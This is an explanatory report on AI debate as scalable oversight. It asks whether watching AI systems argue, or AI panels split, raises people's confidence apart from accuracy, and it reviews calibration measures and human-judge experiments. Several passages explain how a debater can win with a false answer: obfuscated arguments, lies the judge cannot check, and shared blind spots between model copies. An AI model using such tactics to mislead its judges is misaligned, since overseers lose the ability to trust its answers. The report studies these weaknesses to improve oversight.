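# Does watching AI systems disagree raise human trust, whether or not they are right?

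## What the question is and how confidence is separated from accuracy

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person or another AI model reads the exchange and decides between them. Researchers proposed it as a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI on questions they could not check unaided. People who watch AI systems disagree may become more confident in a conclusion or trust the systems more. How much that matters depends on whether only the people who reached the right answer become more confident, or everyone does.

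*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) includes the transcript of one such case. A participant read the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to COVID-19, and answered "false" with a confidence of 53 out of 100. This was correct according to the researchers' answer key. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued over the claim for three rounds. The first cited a British study in which 43% of male plasma donors and 29% of female donors had enough antibodies to enter a trial. The second replied that men lose their antibodies faster. The participant could question both but could not open the studies. At the end, the participant switched to "true" with a confidence of 78 and wrote that the first debater "wins hands down".

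Another participant in the same experiment read that most patients who recover from the virus will make antibodies. This person began at "false" with a confidence of 61 and ended at "true" with 85, which was correct. So the person whom the debate led into a mistake gained 25 points, and the person whom it led out of one gained 24. The researchers chose both transcripts to illustrate changed minds, so they are no guide to averages. They do show why a rise in confidence is hard to interpret by itself. (Accuracy in these experiments also means agreement with an answer key, and keys can be arguable. Even the debater for "false" granted that men may produce more antibodies at first.)

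### Debaters, consultants, judges and spectators

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the original game. Two agents state their answers to a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to expose the other's errors. In the paper's example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's objection might have felt quite sure of Alaska, only because they didn't know about the expedited service.

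In most experiments the researchers assign the sides, so that one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual comparison, consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge can still ask questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's word allowance so that judges would see as much argument per round as in a debate. A judge who believed every consultant would be right 50% of the time.

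A judge, in this literature, is the person or model that must choose an answer at the end, while a spectator only watches. Judges often have a reason to look for mistakes. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, for example, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) paid theirs an extra $0.50 for naming the real culprit in a detective story. Spectators usually have no such stake. *Shaping Opinion* (2026) describes an experiment with spectators, who watched AI agents argue for regulation, freedom or education in a dispute over governance. Most experiments on AI debate have used judges, and their findings may not carry over to spectators.

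### Confidence, trust, reliance and legitimacy

Studies of these exchanges measure at least four different things, sometimes under the same name.

Confidence is how sure people say they are of their own answer. Trust in the system is how far they expect an AI system, or a procedure that uses several, to be right or fair. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answer was to be correct, which is trust in the system on a single question. On the multiple-choice questions, people then adopted the model's answer 82% of the time, and on those questions trust in the model and confidence in their own answer were nearly the same. After a debate the two can differ, because viewers have just watched one AI system argue fluently for a wrong answer and could leave surer of their own conclusion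 but warier of AI in general.

Reliance is the behaviour of following an AI's advice in an actual choice, and over-reliance is following it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed experiments on AI advice and stress that trust is a poor guide to reliance, since people may have to rely on a system they do not trust much. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, were in that position. One called AI "terrible at math", but it was the only help available at two in the morning. The students trusted human experts more than AI but turned to them less often. Researchers have long confused trust with reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on AI systems that explain their outputs, notes that some researchers try to measure "trust" with a questionnaire and others by observing behaviour.

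Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision was made in an acceptable way and deserves to be followed, even by those who dislike it. A tenant who loses a dispute may have little confidence that the ruling is correct and still consider it legitimate because both sides had a hearing. Conversely, someone may get the result they wanted from a process they consider rigged.

*Shaping Opinion* shows how much results can differ between these measures. After watching the AI agents argue, the main group's average rating of AI's reliability for school tasks fell from 2.90 to 2.71, a drop small enough that chance could explain it (p = .055). In a separate pilot group, 91.3% agreed that the AI exchange was more truthful than human political debate. The pilot result alone would suggest that watching AI systems argue impresses people, but the school-task ratings show no sign of that.

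### Confidence that is independent of accuracy

To separate confidence from accuracy, researchers can ask viewers for an answer and their confidence in it before and after an exchange, then compare the average rise in confidence between viewers whose final answer is right and those whose final answer is wrong. If the two rises are equal, confidence has increased independently of accuracy. If confidence rises more among viewers who end up right, the increase is at least partly related to accuracy.

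Steyvers and colleagues found something close to the independent pattern with a single AI and no disagreement. When they gave people longer explanations of a model's answer, people became more confident that the answer was correct but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, which is the chance that people are more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

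This report uses three measures. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days for which she forecasts a 60% chance. Many studies use a rough version that compares average confidence with overall accuracy. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* defines discrimination as average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on incorrect ones.

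The Brier score combines the two in one number:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − c)²

Here N is the number of answers, f is the stated probability of being right, between 0 and 1, and c is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Someone who is certain and right scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone who always claims 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, show that the score breaks into three parts:

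Brier score = O + C − R

O is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it depends only on the share of answers that were right. C is the calibration error, the average squared difference between each stated level of confidence and the share of correct answers at that level. R is resolution, which grows as correct and incorrect answers separate into different levels of confidence.

They imagine a woman who gets 60% of a quiz right and claims 90% confidence on every correct answer and 80% on every wrong one. Her confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers by 10 points, but she is badly overconfident, claiming 86% on average. Her Brier score is 0.262, slightly worse than the 0.25 she would have got by claiming 50% every time.

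### An invented example

Suppose that before 100 viewers watch anything, 50 are right and all 100 report 60% confidence. The table shows three possible outcomes after they watch.

| | Viewers who are right | Confidence of the right | Confidence of the wrong | Average confidence minus accuracy | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 60% | 60% | 10 points | 0 | 0.260 |
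| (a) | 50 | 75% | 75% | 25 points | 0 | 0.313 |
| (b) | 65 | 70% | 70% | 5 points | 0 | 0.230 |
| (c) | 65 | 75% | 50% | 1.25 points | 25 points | 0.128 |

Outcome (a) is the plain bad case. Nobody has learned anything and everybody is 15 points surer.

Outcome (b) is harder to spot. Accuracy has risen, the gap between average confidence and accuracy has halved from 10 points to 5, and the Brier score has improved. A study that reported only those figures could fairly conclude that the exchange had improved calibration. The exchange did lead 15 more viewers to the right answer, but it also made the 35 who are still wrong 10 points more confident, the same increase as among the viewers who are right.

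In (c), confidence has risen 15 points among viewers who are right and fallen 10 points among those who are wrong. Anyone acting on these viewers' answers could use this difference by giving less weight to the unsure ones. But a strict calibration measure would rank (c) last. All the viewers who state 75% confidence are right and all those who state 50% are wrong, so stated confidence differs from the actual share of right answers by almost 34 points on average, compared with 5 points in (b). Studies therefore need to measure discrimination as well as calibration.

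The example assumes that everyone starts with the same confidence, which isn't true of real viewers. The people who are still wrong after a debate may have been the most confident before it. It is safer to follow individuals before and after the debate, as Rahman and colleagues did when they separated judges who stayed right, stayed wrong, or switched in either direction.

### Scales and comparison groups

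This arithmetic assumes that a reported 70 means a 70% chance of being right, but often it doesn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a scale from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident", and a person can feel moderately confident without having any probability in mind. The mismatch is visible on questions with two possible answers, where someone who gives their own answer a 30% chance should pick the other one. Rahman and colleagues nonetheless had a category of judges with starting confidence between 0 and 40. The study's Brier scores, 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, treat such ratings as probabilities, so the comparison between the scores is more informative than either score alone.

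Some experiments avoid the problem by asking for probabilities. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges divided 100% between the two answers. Their score was the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before the penalty, a judge who gave the correct answer 70% scored about −0.5, and one who gave it 30% scored about −1.7. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe.

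A rating scale can still be used to test discrimination, which requires only that people give higher ratings when they are right. Judges in the study by Carro and colleagues showed discrimination after reading a debate. Overall, 61.3% of them were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more.

Comparing confidence before and after a debate can also mislead. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, consultancy tended to raise judges' confidence whether or not they were right, while the share of right answers fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. These judges had not seen AI systems disagree. Reading about a topic, thinking it over or answering the same question again could each make people surer, so a researcher who saw confidence rise after a debate and had no comparison group might easily credit the debate.

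The comparison group must also consist of similar people. Rahman and colleagues ran their consultancy sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 participants for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Some of the debate judges' better Brier score may therefore come from this selection and their earlier practice. With random assignment, if confidence rose by 10 points after consultancy and by 14 after debate, the presence of an opponent would account for the 4-point difference. The next step would be to check whether the judges who gained that extra confidence were right.

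## Theory: what a disagreement can tell an observer who cannot check the facts

An observer who can't check the facts in a dispute, whether a judge or a spectator, can still notice which side is more convincing. That impression is worth something only if the correct side usually makes it. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and let q be the probability that this observer finds the right answer's defender more convincing. If the defender of an answer comes out ahead, Bayes' rule gives the observer's new odds on that answer:

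odds after the dispute = odds before × q / (1 − q)

If the opponent is more convincing, the observer divides the odds by q / (1 − q) instead. An observer who starts at even odds should therefore end with confidence q in the more convincing side.

Now suppose q is 0.6 but the observer believes it is 0.9. They will pick the right answer 60% of the time and report 90% confidence, so they are overconfident by 30 percentage points. Their accuracy has improved from 50% to 60%, but their Brier score has worsened from 0.25 to 0.33. The observer may be unable to detect the problem from the exchange itself, because both sides can have equal time, stay on the subject and cite evidence even when q is only 0.6. To learn q, the observer needs outside information, such as a record of earlier disputes whose answers later became known.

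A wrong belief about q can also mislead an observer who starts with an opinion. Suppose an observer is 80% sure of answer A and q is 0.6. If they know q, their confidence in A should rise to 86% when A's defender is more convincing and fall to 73% when B's is. If they think q is 0.9, their confidence would fall to 31% in the second case and they would switch to B, although A is still the better bet. The correct figures of 86% and 73% should occur 56% and 44% of the time, so their weighted average is the original 80%. An observer who grows surer of their first answer whichever side is more convincing is therefore not responding to the evidence.

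An observer who knows q is well calibrated but, like the viewers in outcome (b) of the invented example above, has no discrimination. To do better, they must tell a decisive win from a narrow one. If q is 0.9 in half of disputes and 0.6 in the other half, and the observer can tell which kind they are watching, their average confidence is 78% when right and 66% when wrong.

### Why lies might be harder to defend

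The case for expecting a high q in AI debate depends on the premise, stated by Irving and colleagues in 2018, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent can choose any one part to disprove.

Their clearest example is about counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, far too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process. With a range of a billion numbers, about 30 halvings leave a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and one small check, but Bob can expose any false total if he plays well.

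Irving and colleagues generalised this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick checks can verify an unopposed proof for any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once supplied. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. It contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They also compared the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score, and the winner is probably the better player.

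The researchers tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with a computer program as the judge. The program identified 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels. Two agents who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one declared in advance. The honest agent won on 88.9% of images, even though they counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar didn't have to declare a digit in advance, the honest agent won on 74.4%.

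So q can be high, at least when the debaters cannot lie about the evidence. The agents could choose misleading pixels but not invent them. But q also varied by question. The successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, such as a 4 passed off as a 9. An observer who knew only the average q would have been overconfident on those images.

### Where the premise fails

As Michael and colleagues describe the original proposal, the judge could take an opponent's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof that the argument is correct. That inference requires that the opponent can find any flaw and that the judge can recognise it, and neither is guaranteed.

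*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which the opponent can only guess which step is false. In a hundred-step proof with one error, for example, an honest debater who knows the conclusion is wrong will probably challenge a sound step and look foolish when the other side defends it. On questions like this, q could fall below one half, and an observer would then have reason to doubt the more convincing side.

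Even when the opponent finds the flaw, this may not help the observer. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. They also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The judge might still be able to check one small inference at the end, but they conceded that this would leave readers uneasy. They considered it an empirical question whether people are good enough judges.

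Some evidence from AI judges suggests that a critic can make a judge less careful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) covers coding and logic tasks in which one model proposed an answer, another criticised it and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the criticism as claims to verify. In the other two pairings, the share of cases in which judges verified claims fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' performance, so a long exchange may deserve little more confidence than a single good criticism. Because the judges were all models, the study does not establish whether people also check less when someone else appears to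 be checking.

The calculation with q assumed that one of the two answers was right. If there is a 20% chance that both are wrong, and the right side wins 90% of the remaining disputes, the winner is right only 72% of the time. Even when both answers are wrong, one side will usually look more convincing. Irving and colleagues' debaters chose their own answers, and could choose the same one, so a debater who saw a better third option had a reason to propose it. Debaters who are assigned sides can't do that. Researchers can make sure that one of the assigned answers is correct, but somebody who asks two chatbots to argue over a business plan can't.

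A further difficulty with debates between two copies of one model is that the copies share gaps in their knowledge. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same model for both sides to keep the debaters equal in strength, since a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. But if the model has learned a false fact, neither copy is likely to challenge it, and the observer will see two opponents agree and may well take that as confirmation.

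### Rival parties with evidence to show

Economists have an older argument for trusting disputes. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who know the facts, want to influence a decision, and can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the result in *Competition in Persuasion*, the parties reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. For example, if a landlord and a tenant both hold the signed lease, whichever of them it favours will produce it. In this ideal case q is 1.

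Related results suggest that opposition can be useful under other conditions. Dewatripont and Tirole found in 1999 that an employer who can't observe how hard people search for evidence does better with two opposed advocates than with one neutral investigator. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, Shin showed in 1998 that two opposed parties with independent evidence always provide more information than a single piece of evidence that the decision-maker sees directly. That result may not apply to two copies of a model working from the same material, because their evidence may not be independent.

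Competition can also reduce the information people get. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of all patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can publish full results for its own drug or nothing. If neither publishes, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%. But if only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, because some patients whom the published drug won't help buy the rival's drug instead. Each company does better by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies could also publish results about each other's drugs, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Debaters therefore need to be able to expose weaknesses in the other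 side's case as well as present their own case.

AI debaters can also make false statements, which Milgrom and Roberts' parties cannot. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) notes that a decision-maker can always choose correctly by relying on well-informed rivals if those rivals would lose too much by misreporting, and then examines what happens when they would lose less. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, model two opposed sources who lose more by telling bigger lies. In the equilibrium they study, both sources tell the truth when the case is clear and sometimes distort it when the case is close. Adding a rival helps the audience when that rival would lose enough by lying. But a sufficiently sceptical audience with one biased source can be better off than an audience with two.

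The main risk an AI debater takes in making a false claim is losing the debate. That risk is lowest when the observer is least able to recognise a lie, which is also when people would most want help. Michael and colleagues allowed their debaters to quote from a source that the observer trusts. Such quotations bring a debate closer to the conditions of the 1986 result.

### Panels that split

When researchers assign sides, the mere fact that two AI systems disagree tells the observer nothing, since they would have disagreed whatever the truth was. It is different when several advisers answer independently and some happen to dissent. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if independent advisers are each right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more reliable as their number grows. For n advisers who are each right with probability p, the chance that they don't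 all agree is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

which also grows with n. The table gives the figures for advisers who are right 90% of the time.

| Advisers | Majority is right | At least one dissents | Majority is right when someone dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.2% | 27% | 90.0% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 41% | 97.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 61% | 99.9% |

A panel of five advisers is more reliable than a panel of three, but its members also disagree more often. An observer who treats any dissent as a bad sign would trust the more reliable panel less.

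The size of the split still matters. If advisers are independent and each is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are p / (1 − p) raised to the power of the margin. When each adviser is right 90% of the time, a 4–1 majority is right 99.9% of the time, but a 3–2 majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, compared how quickly reliability and visible disagreement grow with the number of advisers. They call dissent visible only when each side has at least two votes. With 20 advisers that are each 90% accurate, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user still sees visible dissent in about 61% of cases.

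They found that when advisers are less than 80% accurate, a visible split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This first happens with 6 advisers at 60% accuracy and with 14 at 70%. It never happens at 80% or above. The boundary is at 80% because, for large panels of n advisers with accuracy p, the chance of near-unanimity shrinks roughly like pⁿ and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (4p(1 − p))^(n/2). The two shrink at the same rate when p² = 4p(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8.

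The margin of the vote is more useful to an observer than the boundary. A panel of 14 advisers, each 70% accurate, is both split and right 89% of the time. The boundary also depends on the advisers' accuracy on the particular question, which users rarely know. Sasahara and colleagues report no experiment on people and leave open how users respond to a split, but they point out that trusting a panel less after a narrow vote can be correct. For the same 14 advisers, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but 84.5% after an 8–6 vote.

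### Advisers that make the same mistakes

These figures assume independent errors, and AI models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models, so errors may not become more independent as models improve.

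Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli estimated the number of effectively independent votes as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, when independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%.

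When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been right 99.99% of the time, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. They were all wrong on 51. Many items were ambiguous by design, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share. The majority was right on only about 63% of the items that divided the panel (calculated by subtraction), so an observer would still have been justified in trusting unanimous verdicts a good deal more than split ones.

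Sasahara and colleagues' simulations show that a panel of correlated advisers can look more united than an independent one, even though its unanimous answers are less reliable. With 14 independent advisers, each 70% accurate, the panel visibly splits on 95% of questions and is unanimously wrong on about one in 20 million. With a moderate correlation (0.5 on the scale they used), it splits on only 63% of questions and is unanimously wrong on about one in 66.

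The correct answer is often present but outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5% and the majority on only 84.3%. Asking one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. If it answers a question correctly only 30% of the time, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. An observer can't detect this from how often the answers split, because splits are exactly as frequent at 30% accuracy as at 70%.

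### Predictions that experiments can test

Researchers can measure q by counting how often the correct side persuades people on a set of questions. They could then tell viewers this track record before a debate. Viewers with no prior opinion should be about 30 percentage points less confident when the record is 60% than when it is 90%. If their confidence hardly differs, it comes from something other than the debate's value as evidence.

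Viewers should also become less sure of their first answer when its defender does worse. Some questions should offer two wrong answers and let viewers choose "neither", to test whether a lively argument makes them overlook the possibility that both sides are wrong. Flaws that viewers can check should affect their confidence differently from flaws they can't. If viewers are well calibrated, their confidence should change little after a debate over claims they can't check.

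When a panel of AI systems votes on an answer, people should be more confident in it the larger the majority. An experiment could show participants the same majority answer with votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. If they lose as much confidence at 4–1 as at 3–2, they are reacting to the presence of dissent and not to its size. Experiments with several AI advisers have begun to measure this response. Researchers could also tell some participants that the five votes came from separately developed models and others that they came from one model asked five times. A unanimous vote should be less convincing to the second group.

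## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

The earliest experiments with human judges tested whether debates helped people answer hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave people one or two turns of argument for competing answers and limited time to skim the text. These short debates did not improve accuracy, as Carro and colleagues recount. A year later, Michael and colleagues had more success with longer debates between people. Their judges could not see the text, but the debaters could quote from it. Judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Khan and colleagues then used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Rahman and colleagues report that its human judges were up to 88% accurate.

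These figures measure only accuracy, and judges who are right 84% of the time can still be overconfident. The conditions were also favourable, because judges could rely on quotations from the text. Two later studies asked people how confident they were before and after each exchange, and neither gave judges a trusted text.

### Changes in accuracy and confidence

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments in 2026 with a total of 507 people. Their questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one such pair, the United States in the 1970s either banned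 supersonic passenger flights or funded exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unviable.

Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two specific statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. The participant read the transcript and answered the same question again. In the consultancy experiment, people instead chatted with one copy of the model. Each person judged only one exchange, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

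The table gives results for everyone, then separately for people whose general belief was initially right and those whose belief was initially wrong. The last column is average confidence minus accuracy, so a positive figure suggests overconfidence, although the confidence ratings are not strict probabilities.

| | Accuracy before → after | Confidence before → after | Confidence minus accuracy, before → after |
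|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all 92 judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | 16.9 → 10.3 |
| Right general belief (47) | 61.7% → 70.2% | 55.3 → 66.2 | −6.4 → −4.0 |
| Wrong general belief (45) | 20.0% → 44.4% | 61.2 → 69.6 | 41.2 → 25.2 |
| Consultancy, all 80 judges | 51.3% → 48.8% | 57.4 → 73.4 | 6.2 → 24.6 |
| Right general belief (48) | 60.4% → 58.3% | 57.8 → 72.7 | −2.7 → 14.4 |
| Wrong general belief (32) | 37.5% → 34.4% | 57.0 → 74.4 | 19.5 → 40.0 |

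In this experiment, people gained less confidence from watching two AI systems debate (about 10 points) than from consultancy, in which they talked to one AI system that nobody opposed (about 16 points). After debate, accuracy also rose by 16 points (p = .028), and overconfidence fell by more than a third. After consultancy, accuracy fell slightly, and the gap between confidence and accuracy quadrupled.

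The results are less reassuring when people are grouped by their general beliefs. After the debate, people who started with the wrong general belief were right 44% of the time, and people who started with the right one were right 70% of the time. Yet the group that started with the wrong belief was slightly more confident. The debate raised confidence by 8 points in that group and 11 points in the other. These subgroups are small, and none of their changes in accuracy was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

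The 16-point rise in accuracy probably overstates the benefit. In two of the other experiments, people also answered a question, read a debate and answered again, before going on to a group discussion. Between the two answers, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one experiment and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, and neither increase was significant by itself. The main experiment's judges finished between these two groups in accuracy, but they had started about 10 points lower than either.

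Combining the three groups gives a steadier estimate (calculated here from the percentages for each group). After people read a debate, their accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, and their average confidence rose from 59 to 68. Of those who changed their answers, 58 switched from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, a split that would be very unlikely if the debates had no effect on accuracy. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.7 points before the debate and 9.5 points after it, so the debates left people about as overconfident as they had been.

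The questions may also have made the truth unusually easy to defend. For all ten topics, the true general statement was that the technology exists, that scientists have made the discovery, or that they are making progress. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently with its side's general statement. In the debate about American policy, one debater could point out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent had to maintain that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. With more freedom, the opponent would probably have conceded that Concorde existed and disputed the policy instead. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts in each field check them.

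### Judges with strong opinions

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had firm views. They surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. The researchers ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Judges with mainstream beliefs accounted for most of the difference. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate and fell from 63.4% to about 56% after consultancy. Sceptics improved in both conditions, from 62.0% to 69.0% after debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% after consultancy. However, the difference between mainstream judges and sceptics was not statistically significant in a model that allowed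 for repeated judgments by the same person (p = .13).

The repeated judgments also affect the other figures. The 448 debate sessions came from only 51 people, who were selected after the consultancy sessions, so the data contain less information than 448 separate judges would have provided.

In the final version of the study, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and reported that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The COVID-19 figures did not change, and debate's overall advantage there was 10 points, so its advantage on climate was presumably closer to 4.

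On the COVID-19 claims, the judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Accuracy alone accounts for 0.030 of this 0.104 difference, because the term in the first section's formula that depends only on accuracy is 0.210 for the debate judges and 0.240 for the consultancy judges. The other 0.074 must come from the confidence ratings, through better calibration, better resolution or both.

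The debate judges did substantially better than the consultancy judges, but only a little better than the 0.25 they would have scored by claiming 50% every time. They would have scored 0.210 by claiming 70% for every answer. Judges were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they rated their confidence above 80.

### Which judges change their minds

Both studies show a pattern that is not visible in the average changes. The next table shows how often judges who started right ended up wrong, and how often those who started wrong ended up right. Rahman and colleagues reported these figures by starting confidence. The figures for Carro and colleagues are calculated from the numbers of judges who switched in the experiment with 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges.

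| | Right, then wrong: debate | Right, then wrong: consultancy | Wrong, then right: debate | Wrong, then right: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 11% | 44% | 35% | 41% |
| Rahman and colleagues, low starting confidence | 12% | 41% | 62% | 54% |
| Moderate starting confidence | 20% | 36% | 50% | 47% |
| Strong starting confidence | 13% | 27% | 33% | 42% |

Fewer people gave up a correct answer after debate than after consultancy, but debate did not clearly correct more mistakes. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges in the consultancy condition abandoned 44% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones, so whether they changed their minds depended very little on whether they had been right. After debate, judges were about three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one.

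In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy experiments, judges who began with the true answer gave in about half the time when a consultant argued for a false one. Judges with mainstream beliefs gave in 60% of the time. Consultants who argued for the truth persuaded mistaken judges at least 75% of the time. People were therefore somewhat harder to persuade of something false, but many still accepted it without an opponent to point out the problem.

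The table also shows that Rahman and colleagues' judges corrected 62% of the wrong answers they had held with low confidence, but only 33% of those held with strong confidence. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose 4 to 5 points more among people who were less confident beforehand than among those who were more confident, though this difference could be due to chance. If confident mistakes are harder to correct, that is another reason to look at the changes within each person.

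### Confidence among judges who stay wrong

Rahman and colleagues followed those changes by sorting judges according to whether they stayed right, stayed wrong or switched. Judges with mainstream beliefs who stayed wrong became 9.9 points more confident after debate and 20.0 points more confident after consultancy. Having an opponent argue for the right answer halved the increase, but these judges still became more confident in their mistake after reading and rejecting that argument.

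Sceptics who stayed right became 16.7 points more confident after debate and 10.4 points more confident after consultancy. Debate therefore seems to have shifted confidence in a useful direction, with larger gains for some judges who were right and smaller gains for some who were wrong. But the comparison is loose, because the 16.7-point figure is for sceptics and the 9.9-point figure is for judges with mainstream beliefs. The result resembles outcome (b) in the first section's invented example, perhaps with some of the useful separation in outcome (c).

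The researchers also combined each judge's answer and confidence into one measure, which rises when a judge becomes surer of a right answer, becomes less sure of a wrong one, or switches from a wrong answer to the right one. It rose after debate in 59% of sessions with mainstream judges and 60% with sceptics, compared with 47% and 50% after consultancy. In about two out of five debates, the judge ended up either as far from the truth as before or further from it.

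High confidence after a debate can still be a sign that the answer is right. Carro and colleagues found that judges who had read a debate, including people from the discussion experiments, were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was 85 or more. These very confident judgments made up 27.6% of the total, which implies that about 56% of the rest were correct. That 19-point difference is useful, but if the ratings meant anything like probabilities, the very confident judges were overconfident by at least 10 points. The figures cover only judgments made after the debate, so they can't show whether reading it made confidence a better guide than before.

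The pattern also does not hold in every experiment. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one AI debate about a detective story. They found that the way a side presented its arguments shifted verdicts. They also found that confidence did not track accuracy, with the most confident judges right less than half the time.

### New questions on the same topic

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could use what they learned from a debate to answer related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. For instance, someone who had read about American policy on supersonic flight might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight.

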